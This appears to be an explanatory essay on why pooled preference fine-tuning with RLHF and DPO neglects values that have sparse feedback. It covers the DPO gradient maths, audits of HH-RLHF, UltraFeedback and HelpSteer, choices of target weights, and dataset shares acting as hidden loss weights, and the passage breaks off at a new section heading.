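# Why joint preference fine-tuning neglects values with sparse feedback

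## How preference fine-tuning turns many values into one policy

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate sample answers. Developers then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and adjust the model until it favours responses like the marked ones.

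Judging which response is "better" usually involves several criteria. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wanted the responses of OpenAI's InstructGPT models to be helpful, honest and harmless (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each criterion is a value dimension, or value for short. A value is common if it decides many of the comparisons in a dataset and sparse if it decides few. In pooled training, developers fine-tune one model on all the comparisons together, whatever value each one expresses. A model trained this way may learn the common values and neglect the sparse ones.

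### From preference pairs to a policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). To learn from such pairs, researchers need an assumption about where the marks come from. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference in reward:

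$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

There are two ways to train a model on preference pairs, and the older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and the team split each ranking into pairs. They used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which outputs one number per response. Finally, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability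 of high-scoring text. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point. The language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, and the frozen copy from which it starts is called the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution to the reinforcement learning problem. For any reward $r$, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

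$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty ties the policy to the reference model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains is the margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response than the reference model does. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the policy, divided by its probability under the reference model. The margin is then

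$$m = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$$

The DPO loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$ over all pairs, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets is a direction of change that makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ sets how strongly the pair moves the policy in that direction. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every factor is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the factor falls to 0.12 at a margin of 20 and to 0.02 at a margin of 40. If the policy has come to order a pair wrongly, with a margin of −20, the factor is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this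 factor could cause the model to degenerate.

The factor depends only on the pair's margin, not on which value decided the pair. As the policy fits the pairs of a common value, those pairs contribute less to each update, and pairs it has not yet fitted make up a larger share. Pooled training therefore has some tendency to fit sparse values if it runs long enough.

### What a single verdict leaves out

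Suppose a user writes, "I take tablets for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Response A is a yes, with a dose, a timetable, some stretching exercises and a false assurance that the two drugs never interact. Response B is a two-sentence warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these tablets, with advice to check with a pharmacist first. A is more complete, but B is more accurate, safer and shorter. The annotator picks one, and the dataset records the pick without the reason. Each of the four criteria (completeness, accuracy, safety and brevity) can favour A, favour B or leave them level, so there are 81 possible patterns of judgement, but the label holds only one bit of information.

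The preference label also depends on instructions that the dataset does not contain. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training labels, they told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead, unless one response was much more helpful and the task was not high-stakes, as medical advice would be. An annotator could therefore correctly choose response A under the training instructions and response B under the evaluation instructions.

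Several public datasets keep the criteria apart, at least in part. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score responses on four criteria. *HelpSteer* (2023) and its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), contain scores from human annotators. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has one verdict per pair, but the criterion differs between two parts of the data.

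| Dataset | Size | Form of the feedback | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 scores from 1 to 5 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 responses | Human scores from 0 to 4 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each | Scores from 0 to 4 by at least three people | The same five |
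| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 comparisons | Separate verdicts, and one combined verdict | Helpfulness, harmlessness |
| HH-RLHF | About 160,000 comparisons | One verdict per pair | Helpfulness in one part, harmlessness in the other |

Scores must be converted into pairs before DPO can use them. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, formed all six pairs from the four UltraFeedback responses to each prompt. For each criterion, they kept the pairs whose scores differed. The same two responses can therefore appear in the sets for several criteria, sometimes with the preference reversed. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often the response preferred for helpfulness lost on a second criterion. Among pairs with a preference on both criteria, this happened in 2.7% of cases for correctness in HelpSteer and 18.1% for honesty in UltraFeedback.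 For brevity, it happened in 77%. A policy trained mostly on helpfulness will thus often learn something about correctness too, but will mostly learn to avoid brevity.

Some criteria barely differ. HelpSteer2 (Wang et al.) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness, but only 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness. A shortage of pairs labelled "correctness" would therefore matter much less there than it might seem, because helpfulness labels carry much of the same information.

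UltraFeedback scores responses separately on four criteria, but Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores into a single reward when they trained a reward model on them. To find out which value decides a pair, Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's on each criterion. They assigned the pair to the criterion with the largest positive gap and discarded pairs with no positive gap. For example, if B wins the ibuprofen comparison with 5 against 1 on truthfulness and 3 against 4 on helpfulness, the pair is assigned to truthfulness. This definition is workable, but it depends on the quality of the scores. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ mainly in verbosity, tone or writing style and little in underlying values, so a pair assigned to honesty may teach the policy mostly about style.

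Researchers can also sort existing pairs by value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. They searched six public datasets for pairs in which one response clearly fitted a value better, and found enough pairs for 49 of the values.

It is harder to establish whether separate verdicts produce a better policy. Ji and colleagues trained the same models on combined and on separate verdicts. With separate verdicts, the Llama 2 model's win rate over its untuned version was higher on both helpfulness (87.4% versus 84.3%) and harmlessness (94.0% versus 88.6%). For the oldest of their three models, harmlessness barely changed (86.5% versus 86.1%). The runs with separate verdicts also used a different algorithm, with a second model for harm and an explicit constraint,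 so the gains can't all be attributed to the labels. Neither value had sparse feedback, because the separate verdicts covered the same pairs.

### Losses and gradients for a single value

Once each pair is labeled with a value, researchers can compute the DPO loss on one value's pairs alone. This is the per-value loss, $\mathcal{L}_v$. For example, the loss for honesty measures how well the policy orders honesty pairs, even when training uses all the pairs. The pooled loss averages over all pairs, so it weights each per-value loss by that value's share of the data.

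The per-value gradient, $\nabla \mathcal{L}_v$, is the list of changes in the model's parameters that would raise $\mathcal{L}_v$ fastest, so training steps go the opposite way to lower it. A small step that helps one value also helps another if their gradients have a positive inner product, and harms it if the inner product is negative, which researchers call gradient conflict. Kim and Lee estimated gradients for the four UltraFeedback values from 128 pairs each, before any preference training. The average cosine between them was +0.51 on a scale from −1 to +1, so a step for one value would then mostly have helped the others.

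Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, worked out how such directions combine in a simple case. They used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no to statements typical of a given persona, such as "risk seeking", and changed only the model's last layer. The first update is then proportional to the plain average of the behaviours' directions, and each behaviour gains according to the inner product of that average with its own direction. A behaviour whose positive and negative statements are easy to tell apart has a long direction vector and tends to gain more. When Im and Li trained behaviours two at a time, the loss fell faster for the one with the larger predicted gain. Every persona in their data has 500 statements for and 500 against, so a value can lag behind even when it has as much feedback as the others.

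### Values and groups of annotators

Preference fine-tuning can neglect groups of people who share a preference, as well as values, which are criteria. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it. The paper treats this and the mixture of criteria in HH-RLHF as two cases of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input.

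A minority of annotators and a value that governs few prompts can fare differently in joint training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share. If 20% of annotators always prefer A and 80% always prefer B, the fitted preference for A is 20%, and the policy learns B. More data in the same proportions will not help the minority. If instead harmlessness determines every label on a fifth of the prompts and helpfulness determines the rest, no majority opposes harmlessness on its prompts. Harmlessness still has fewer preference pairs and shares parameters with helpfulness, but more data or longer training could in principle make up for that.

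HH-RLHF is close to this second situation. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in open-ended conversations. In other conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful one. The prompt often reveals which criterion applies, so the context is only partly hidden.

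The separation is not complete, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness in a single request. Averaging scores also makes criteria compete over the same pair of responses. An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues falls between separate values and outright conflict. The majority wanted positive movie reviews and was indifferent to length, while the minority wanted concise reviews and was indifferent to sentiment. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups, but the model trained on a single reward wrote positive text and ignored conciseness. This result is more relevant to sparse values than a case of outright disagreement would be. In general, evidence about neglected groups applies to sparse values when two values bear on the same pair, and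 much less when they govern different prompts.

### The question and the main answers

In pooled training, a policy can learn a value with sparse feedback late, weakly or not at all. One possible explanation is that a value's share of the preference pairs acts as its weight, regardless of how important the designers meant it to be. Another is that gradients from other values interfere, since they may be larger than the sparse value's gradients or conflict with them. A third is that a few pairs contain too little information, in which case giving them extra weight will not help much. The opposing view is that a small amount of well-chosen feedback is enough. Experiments that vary a value's share of the data directly test whether sparse feedback leads to neglect, while experiments that balance the data first can only show what else might hold a value back.

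## How unevenly preference datasets cover values, and when that is a fault

All three explanations of neglect depend on some values having little feedback. Counting that feedback is harder than it sounds, because it can be sparse in several ways, and a fix for one kind of sparsity may not help with another.

### Four kinds of sparsity

A preference dataset can contain few prompts where a given value is relevant. Care for users in crisis, for example, is relevant only in conversations with such users. Relabelling existing data won't add these conversations, so developers have to collect or write them.

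In other cases the prompts exist, but the two responses hardly differ on the value, so some other criterion decides the pair. An experiment in *Value Drifts* shows how much this can matter. It tracked models' stances on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by only 0.02. The researchers then took prompts on the eleven topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had another model write one response for each side, which gave 9,453 new pairs. When the supportive response was the preferred one, DPO on these pairs raised the probability by 0.53. The responses now disagreed about the value, but some of the difference must also come from concentration, since every new pair was about one of the topics, while UltraFeedback mixes such prompts with many others.

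A third possibility is that the responses do differ on the value, but nobody recorded a verdict on it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF on 21 principles, one at a time. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, either all the principles that applied favoured the same response or none applied. An annotator's choice shows which principle they put first only when principles conflict. If honesty and safety both favour response B, an annotator who chose B could have based the choice on either.

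Even when the principles favoured the same response, annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of these pairs, and the annotators may have had good reasons that the 21 principles leave out. Still, a value can clearly favour one response without determining which one annotators choose. Separate labels for each criterion would show which response each value favours, without requiring new prompts.

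Finally, a value may have plenty of examples but few people judging each one. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. Raters of the same response gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. That figure includes one-point differences on a five-point scale, so it overstates serious disagreement. But if only one person had rated each response, the label would often have depended on who that person was.

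Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling the disagreement. They fine-tuned seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on the average rating lowered toxicity by 0.229, and training on the majority vote lowered it by 0.158. Both methods reduce a response's ratings to one label, so the gap probably arises because a majority vote discards how strongly people objected. Keeping only unanimous ratings lowered toxicity by just 0.039, but that rule discards most of the data.

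### What the audits counted

In *Value Imprint*, an early attempt to measure coverage, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine journals in philosophy, ethics and related fields for work on human values and sorted what they found into seven groups. Five annotators then assigned one group to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. On a trial batch of 200 texts, the annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They assigned 36.96% of the 6,501 texts to information seeking and 3.12% to justice and rights.

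The team used these labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, and ran it on three full datasets. They classified both the preferred and rejected texts in HH-RLHF. The other two datasets were WebGPT Comparisons, a set of questions and answers from OpenAI, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with sample answers.

| Group of values | HH-RLHF, by hand | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
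|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Justice and rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The broad pattern is believable, but the small numbers are less reliable. The classifier was right about 80% of the time on test data and 84% in a human check of 500 texts. The WebGPT figure of 0.04% is about eight texts out of 19,578, and with that error rate the true number could easily be several times larger. Even in HH-RLHF, the classifier found barely half the share of justice texts that the annotators found in their sample.

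A bigger problem is that each text has only one label, which follows the topic of the conversation, not the quality of the response. An exchange about a user's rights that also calls for accuracy therefore counts towards only one of the two. In one of the examples for wisdom and knowledge, the question is which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the reply names the United States military as a whole. That text counts as coverage of knowledge, although the reply does not answer the question.

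The near-identical shares for preferred and rejected texts in HH-RLHF fit this reading. Both responses in a pair continue the same conversation, so they usually get the same label, whatever made the annotator prefer one of them. The audit therefore measures how many prompts involve a value but can't show how many preferences depend on it. About 3,000 pairs in HH-RLHF (1.76%) concern justice or rights, but annotators might have chosen on those grounds in most of them or almost none. Obi and colleagues concede that the imbalance doesn't necessarily make a model perform badly. They worry at least as much about variety, because a small set of examples covers few of the situations in which justice matters.

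Liu and colleagues came closer to counting pairs that a value could decide. In an October 2026 study, they searched six public datasets for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For every pair and every value, they used a Qwen model to estimate the probability that each response fitted the value better. A pair counted as relevant to that value if the two probabilities differed by at least 0.5. Of 334,610 English-language pairs, 275,377 were relevant to at least one value. The count doesn't depend on which response the original annotators preferred, so it measures what a model could learn from the data after relabelling, which may be more than it could learn from the current labels.

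The team then wanted 4,000 pairs for each value, with no pair serving two values, and could assemble such sets for 49 of the 66. The overall supply was large enough for all 66 sets, which would need 264,000 pairs. But under the rule against overlap, similar values have to split the pairs that fit both. For example, a frank review of a bad poem could serve either honest feedback on creative work or honesty about uncomfortable truths, both of which are on the list. If such pairs could count twice, more values would probably reach 4,000.

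There are also signs of real gaps. The final sets left 79,377 relevant pairs unused, and 93% of these came from just two sources, PKU-SafeRLHF and Community-Alignment, a dataset meant to capture more diverse preferences. Most of the surplus probably concerned values that already had their 4,000 pairs. The paper gives counts for each dataset but not for each value, so the two causes can't be separated. The quota was also a compromise between the size and the number of the sets, and a lower one might have admitted more values. Although only 49 of the 66 values were included, any of the other 17 may have had thousands of relevant pairs.

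The paper's text does not list the 17 values that fell short, but its appendix defines all 66. Plausible candidates include values that apply only to prompts ordinary users seldom write, such as pasted documents that contain hidden instructions, requests for help getting around constitutional limits on power, and aggressive challenges to the model's own existence.

The count excludes the most serious values. Liu and colleagues began with 211 tenets from the constitution and removed those that they could not test in a single exchange or for which they could not produce a bad response. They removed tenets about extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, for the second reason, because models refused to write the violation. A preference pair needs a worse response as well as a better one, so a value can have little preference data because current models rarely violate it.

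How sparse values appear to be in a preference dataset depends heavily on which values are on the audit's list. Liu and colleagues found that 93% of UltraFeedback pairs were relevant to at least one value, whereas *Value Drifts* found that most pairs there differ mainly in style. These findings seem to conflict because the studies count different things as values. In *Value Drifts*, a value is a stance on a contested topic. Liu and colleagues' 66 values include avoiding padding, giving clear answers and keeping caveats in proportion, all of which another researcher might call style.

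### Where the unevenness comes from

Much of this unevenness comes from the people who wrote the prompts and the instructions they were given. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF makes up about 73% of the data. In that part, crowdworkers often asked about topics such as cooking, history and holidays. In the harmlessness part, they had to decide for themselves what counted as harm. Many wrote about theft, drugs, violence or racist language, while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup, or whether time flows only forward. The harmlessness data therefore cover what occurred to crowdworkers who were trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

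Coverage also depends on the responses annotators had to choose between. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the HH-RLHF responses that annotators had preferred as more harmless. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had picked them because the alternative was worse. HH-RLHF therefore has far fewer examples of a good refusal than its size suggests. A model can learn from a pair of bad responses which one is worse, but not what a good response looks like.

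Annotators also find some qualities easier to judge than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including rating longer answers as more helpful and preferring fluent answers that are wrong. Anyone can see that an answer is long, but checking a claim about drug interactions takes time or expertise. In the ibuprofen example, an annotator in a hurry would probably reward the long response with the false assurance. The label would then depend on completeness when it should have depended on accuracy. Expert labels and fact-checking would help, but they cost more, so accuracy can end up deciding few pairs even when half the prompts call for it.

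The choice of annotators affects the labels too. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated the responses 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These differences carried over weakly into training. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. The choice of raters for toxicity had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and vice versa.

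The sample was uneven, with 44% of participants aged 18 to 30 and 4% over 60. Developers sometimes narrow the pool of labellers deliberately. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. A narrow pool changes what a model learns from the toxicity pairs, not how many pairs there are, so adding more from the same people would not help.

### Underweighted compared with what?

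The pooled loss weights each value by its share of the pairs, so it underweights any value whose share is smaller than its target weight. Judging whether a dataset is unfair to a value therefore requires a target weight, for which there are four main candidates.

The simplest approach is to accept the proportions in the feedback. If prompts are a fair sample of what users ask, and every mistake does about the same harm, then training on the pooled feedback minimises the average harm to users, and a value that seldom comes up should get little weight. For example, one of the 66 values in Liu and colleagues' list is to examine whether human ideas such as death and loneliness apply to an AI. Few people ask a chatbot about this, and a clumsy answer does little damage. Replacing preference pairs about more common needs with pairs about this value would make the model worse for most users.

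HH-RLHF meets neither condition. Its prompts reflect the instructions to crowdworkers more than ordinary use, and some mistakes on them do far more harm than others. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't mark severity, so a pair about alphabet soup counts as much as a pair about a violent crime. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, adds that combining all preferences into one reward can systematically favour the dominant value system.

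The harm from neglecting a value depends on how severe its failures are as well as how often it comes up. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations. In 2,000 of them it might pad its answer, which annoys the user and does 1 unit of harm. In 10 of them the user is in crisis, and a bad response does 1,000 units of harm. If the model gets each kind wrong a tenth of the time, the expected harm is 200 units from padding and 1,000 from bad crisis responses. Yet a dataset that mirrored these conversations would hold 200 pairs about padding for every pair about a crisis. If a bad crisis response did only 1 unit of harm, the expected total from crises would be 1 unit, and having so few pairs about them would be fine. The dataset would be the same size in both cases, so we can't tell from the number of pairs alone whether a value's sparse coverage is a problem.

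| Target | Weight on avoiding padding | Weight on crisis responses |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the feedback | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| Protection of the worst-served value | All of it if padding has the higher loss | All of it if crisis responses have the higher loss |
| A specification that multiplies frequency by severity | 17% | 83% |

Equal weights are attractive when nobody knows how much each value matters. The proportions in a dataset are often accidents of budget and recruitment, and equal weights at least keep those proportions from determining what the model learns. They are also easy to state and check, but they depend on how finely someone divides the list of values. If a list has one entry for safety and five for honesty, as a long constitution easily might, honesty gets five times as much weight. Values can also overlap in practice, as correctness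 and helpfulness do in HelpSteer2, and giving each an equal share then comes close to counting one value twice.

One reason to protect the worst-served value is that success on one value may not make up for failure on another. If a model gives someone a dangerous answer about medication, its excellent recipes don't help that person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly suggests that safety-critical uses may need stronger guarantees than good average performance. Protecting the worst-served value also doesn't require an estimate of how often a value comes up.

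However, a high loss does not always mean neglect. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair for some value, the best possible loss is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of a coin toss. A rule that always gives the most weight to the value with the highest loss would keep prioritising that value, even though the model could hardly improve on it. Training algorithms that use worst-case weights therefore need a way to tell whether the model could learn a value better or people simply disagree about it. The ratings that Ali and colleagues collected suggest such disagreement is common.

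The remaining option is to state the weights in a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Before anyone collects data, its writers can consider how often a value matters and how bad a failure would be. Others can then read the weights and object to them. A specification can also include priorities that no set of weights can express. Buyl and colleagues note that in European law the ban on torture is absolute, while freedom of expression can give way to public safety. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh a loss, so an absolute principle needs a separate constraint.

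Buyl and colleagues also provide a way to check data against such a specification. For any two principles, they take the pairs on which the principles disagree and count how often the annotators' choice follows each one. If a specification puts safety before helpfulness but the annotators sided with helpfulness in most conflicts, the labels contradict the specification. Giving safety pairs more weight would not correct that, because many of them would teach the model to put helpfulness first.

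For values that are rare but serious, a specification seems the best of the four targets, because it is the only one that accounts for severity directly. But a list of values doesn't include weights, so someone still has to choose them for the 66 definitions from Anthropic's constitution. Until then, proportional weights are a reasonable default for mild values but a poor one for serious ones.

It also matters who writes the specification. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* proposes judging any choice of values by its criteria, where the values come from, and how they are measured, aggregated and legitimised. It argues that even projects that call themselves collective or pluralistic can fall short of democratic legitimacy. A developer could therefore match its own target weights exactly and still neglect values that matter to the public, and no change to the training data or the loss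 would reveal the mistake.

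## The view that dataset shares act as hidden weights

Developers who pool their preference pairs implicitly weight each value by its share of the pairs. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the drawbacks of running DPO on several datasets at once, since a task with more data contributes more to the total loss. If this is the whole explanation, a value with sparse feedback can be neglected just because its share is small, even if it conflicts with no other value. The arithmetic is correct, but how much damage it does depends mostly on whether the values conflict on the same comparisons.

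### The pooled loss as a weighted sum

Suppose a dataset has $N$ preference pairs and each pair belongs to exactly one value. Let $n_v$ be the number of pairs for value $v$, and let $\ell_i$ be the DPO loss on pair $i$. The pooled loss is the average over all pairs, and grouping its terms by value gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{N}\Big(\frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i \in v}\ell_i\Big) = \sum_v q_v\,\mathcal{L}_v, \qquad q_v = \frac{n_v}{N}$$

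This equality is exact, so pooled training is a case of scalarization, which means minimising a weighted sum of the per-value losses with fixed weights. Here the weights are the shares $q_v$, which can be far from the target weights, as in the example of padding and crisis responses.

The gradient splits in the same way, into $\sum_v q_v \nabla\mathcal{L}_v$, so we can work out what a single training step does for each value. Take a common value with 95% of the pairs and a sparse value with 5%, and suppose that their gradients $g_c$ and $g_s$ both have length 1. A step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta(0.95\,g_c + 0.05\,g_s)$. If the step is small, the sparse value's loss falls by $\eta$ times

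$$g_s \cdot (0.95\,g_c + 0.05\,g_s) = 0.05 + 0.95\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients.

| Cosine between the gradients | Progress on the sparse value | Progress on the common value | Progress on the sparse value with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| −0.053 | 0 | 0.947 | 0.474 |
| −0.2 | −0.14 | 0.94 | 0.4 |

With shares of 95% and 5%, the sparse value's own pairs contribute 0.05 to its progress in every row, and the common value's pairs add to or subtract from that. At a cosine of 0.5, about nine tenths of the sparse value's progress comes from the common value's pairs. Kim and Lee measured an average cosine of 0.51 among the four UltraFeedback values before training, so a small share would have reduced a value's progress there fairly little at the first step.

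With a cosine of −0.2, the policy gets worse at the sparse value even though 5% of its data teach that value. With equal shares, the same conflict would barely matter. The smaller a value's share, the less gradient conflict it takes to reverse progress on that value. For a share $q$ and gradients of equal length, the policy gets worse at the value when the cosine falls below $-q/(1-q)$, which is −0.25 for a share of 20% and about −0.01 for a share of 1%. Gradients of unequal length would shift these thresholds, and some methods alter the gradients to avoid the outcome in the last row.

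The example leaves out pairs that bear on several values at once. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) studies how training on such pairs affects a criterion that didn't decide the preference, such as brevity or correctness. It defines a conflict pair as one where the preferred response is worse on that criterion, and writes the DPO gradient as a sum of two terms, one for conflict pairs and one for all other pairs, each weighted by its share of the dataset. At the start of training, every pair moves the policy with the same strength, so whether the policy gets worse on the criterion depends on how many pairs favour each side and how far apart the two responses are.

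In HelpSteer2, for example, the preferred response is the longer one in 57% of pairs. If the average length difference were the same in both groups, the other 43% would cancel only three quarters of the push towards longer responses, and the policy would become wordier. If the differences in the 43% were a third larger, the two sides would balance. Liu and Yan calculated the ratio between the two sides for six datasets before training, and in all six it correctly indicated whether the policy would get worse on the criterion. On five of the datasets, the damage also grew with exposure to conflict pairs. On the sixth, PKU-SafeRLHF, the ratio had indicated that the data would be self-correcting, and the change stayed negligible.

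These results support the view that shares act as weights, though each pair's effect also depends on its size. But the criteria had no preference pairs of their own, so the results measure how much other values' data harms a value, not how well a model learns a value from a small amount of that value's own data.

### When a small share only causes delay

If two values govern different pairs and one policy can satisfy both, a small share slows learning of the sparse value but does not change where training eventually leads. This happens because the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in the DPO gradient shrinks as the policy fits a pair. A value's weight at any moment is roughly its share times the average of this factor over its pairs.

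At the start, the factor is one half everywhere, and the common value outweighs the sparse one by 19 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for the common value's pairs drops to 0.026 once their margins reach about 36. If the factor for the sparse value's pairs is still one half by then, the two weights are about equal, since 0.95 × 0.026 and 0.05 × 0.5 are both about 0.025. After that, the sparse value has the larger weight.

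A simple model gives an idea of the delay. Assume that the gradients of the two values are orthogonal and of constant length, and that all pairs of one value have the same margin. Write $z = \beta m$, so that $\sigma(z)$ is the probability that the policy's implied reward assigns to the correct ordering. Training for a time $t$ then gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = k\,q\,\sigma(-z), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z + e^{z} - 1 = k\,q\,t$$

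where $k$ is a constant. The left side of the solution depends only on $z$, so the time needed to reach any given level is inversely proportional to the share. A value with 5% of the pairs needs 19 times as long as a value with 95%. When the common value reaches a probability of 95%, the sparse value is at 62%. It reaches 95% too, but only if training goes on for 19 times as long.

Developers seldom train for that long. Im and Li describe one or two passes over the data as standard practice, because longer training risks overfitting. A delay in learning a sparse value can therefore become lasting neglect because training stops. If developers extend the run to help that value, its few pairs are the ones the policy is most likely to memorise.

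In an early experiment, Anthropic researchers varied the shares directly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons and raised the share about harmlessness from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Reward models trained on one value alone scored far below chance on the other. In the table's terms, the sparse value's share was zero and the common value's gradient pointed in the wrong direction for it.

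Adding some data on the missing value changed this quickly, at least in large models. In the largest reward models, with 52 billion parameters, average accuracy on the two values rose steeply as the data mix moved away from either extreme and was nearly flat in between. Smaller models had a more distinct peak in the middle. The researchers suggest that large models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones and can then apply a different standard to each. That fits the case where compatible values apply to different pairs and a modest share of the data is enough.

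The experiment doesn't cover very sparse values, because the smallest share above zero was 10%. It also tested reward models, not the policies trained on them. Because the total number of comparisons was fixed, lowering the harmlessness share from 50% to 10% cut the harmlessness comparisons from 21,000 to 4,200, so any loss of accuracy could come from the lower weight or from having fewer examples.

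*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) describes a more recent comparison of policies, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct were trained on preference data with a fifth, a tenth or a twentieth as much data on honesty and harmlessness as on helpfulness. A tenth usually gave the best average score. So a larger share for the sparser values did not always raise the average, although an average can rise even when the score on one value falls.

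### Some values are easier to learn

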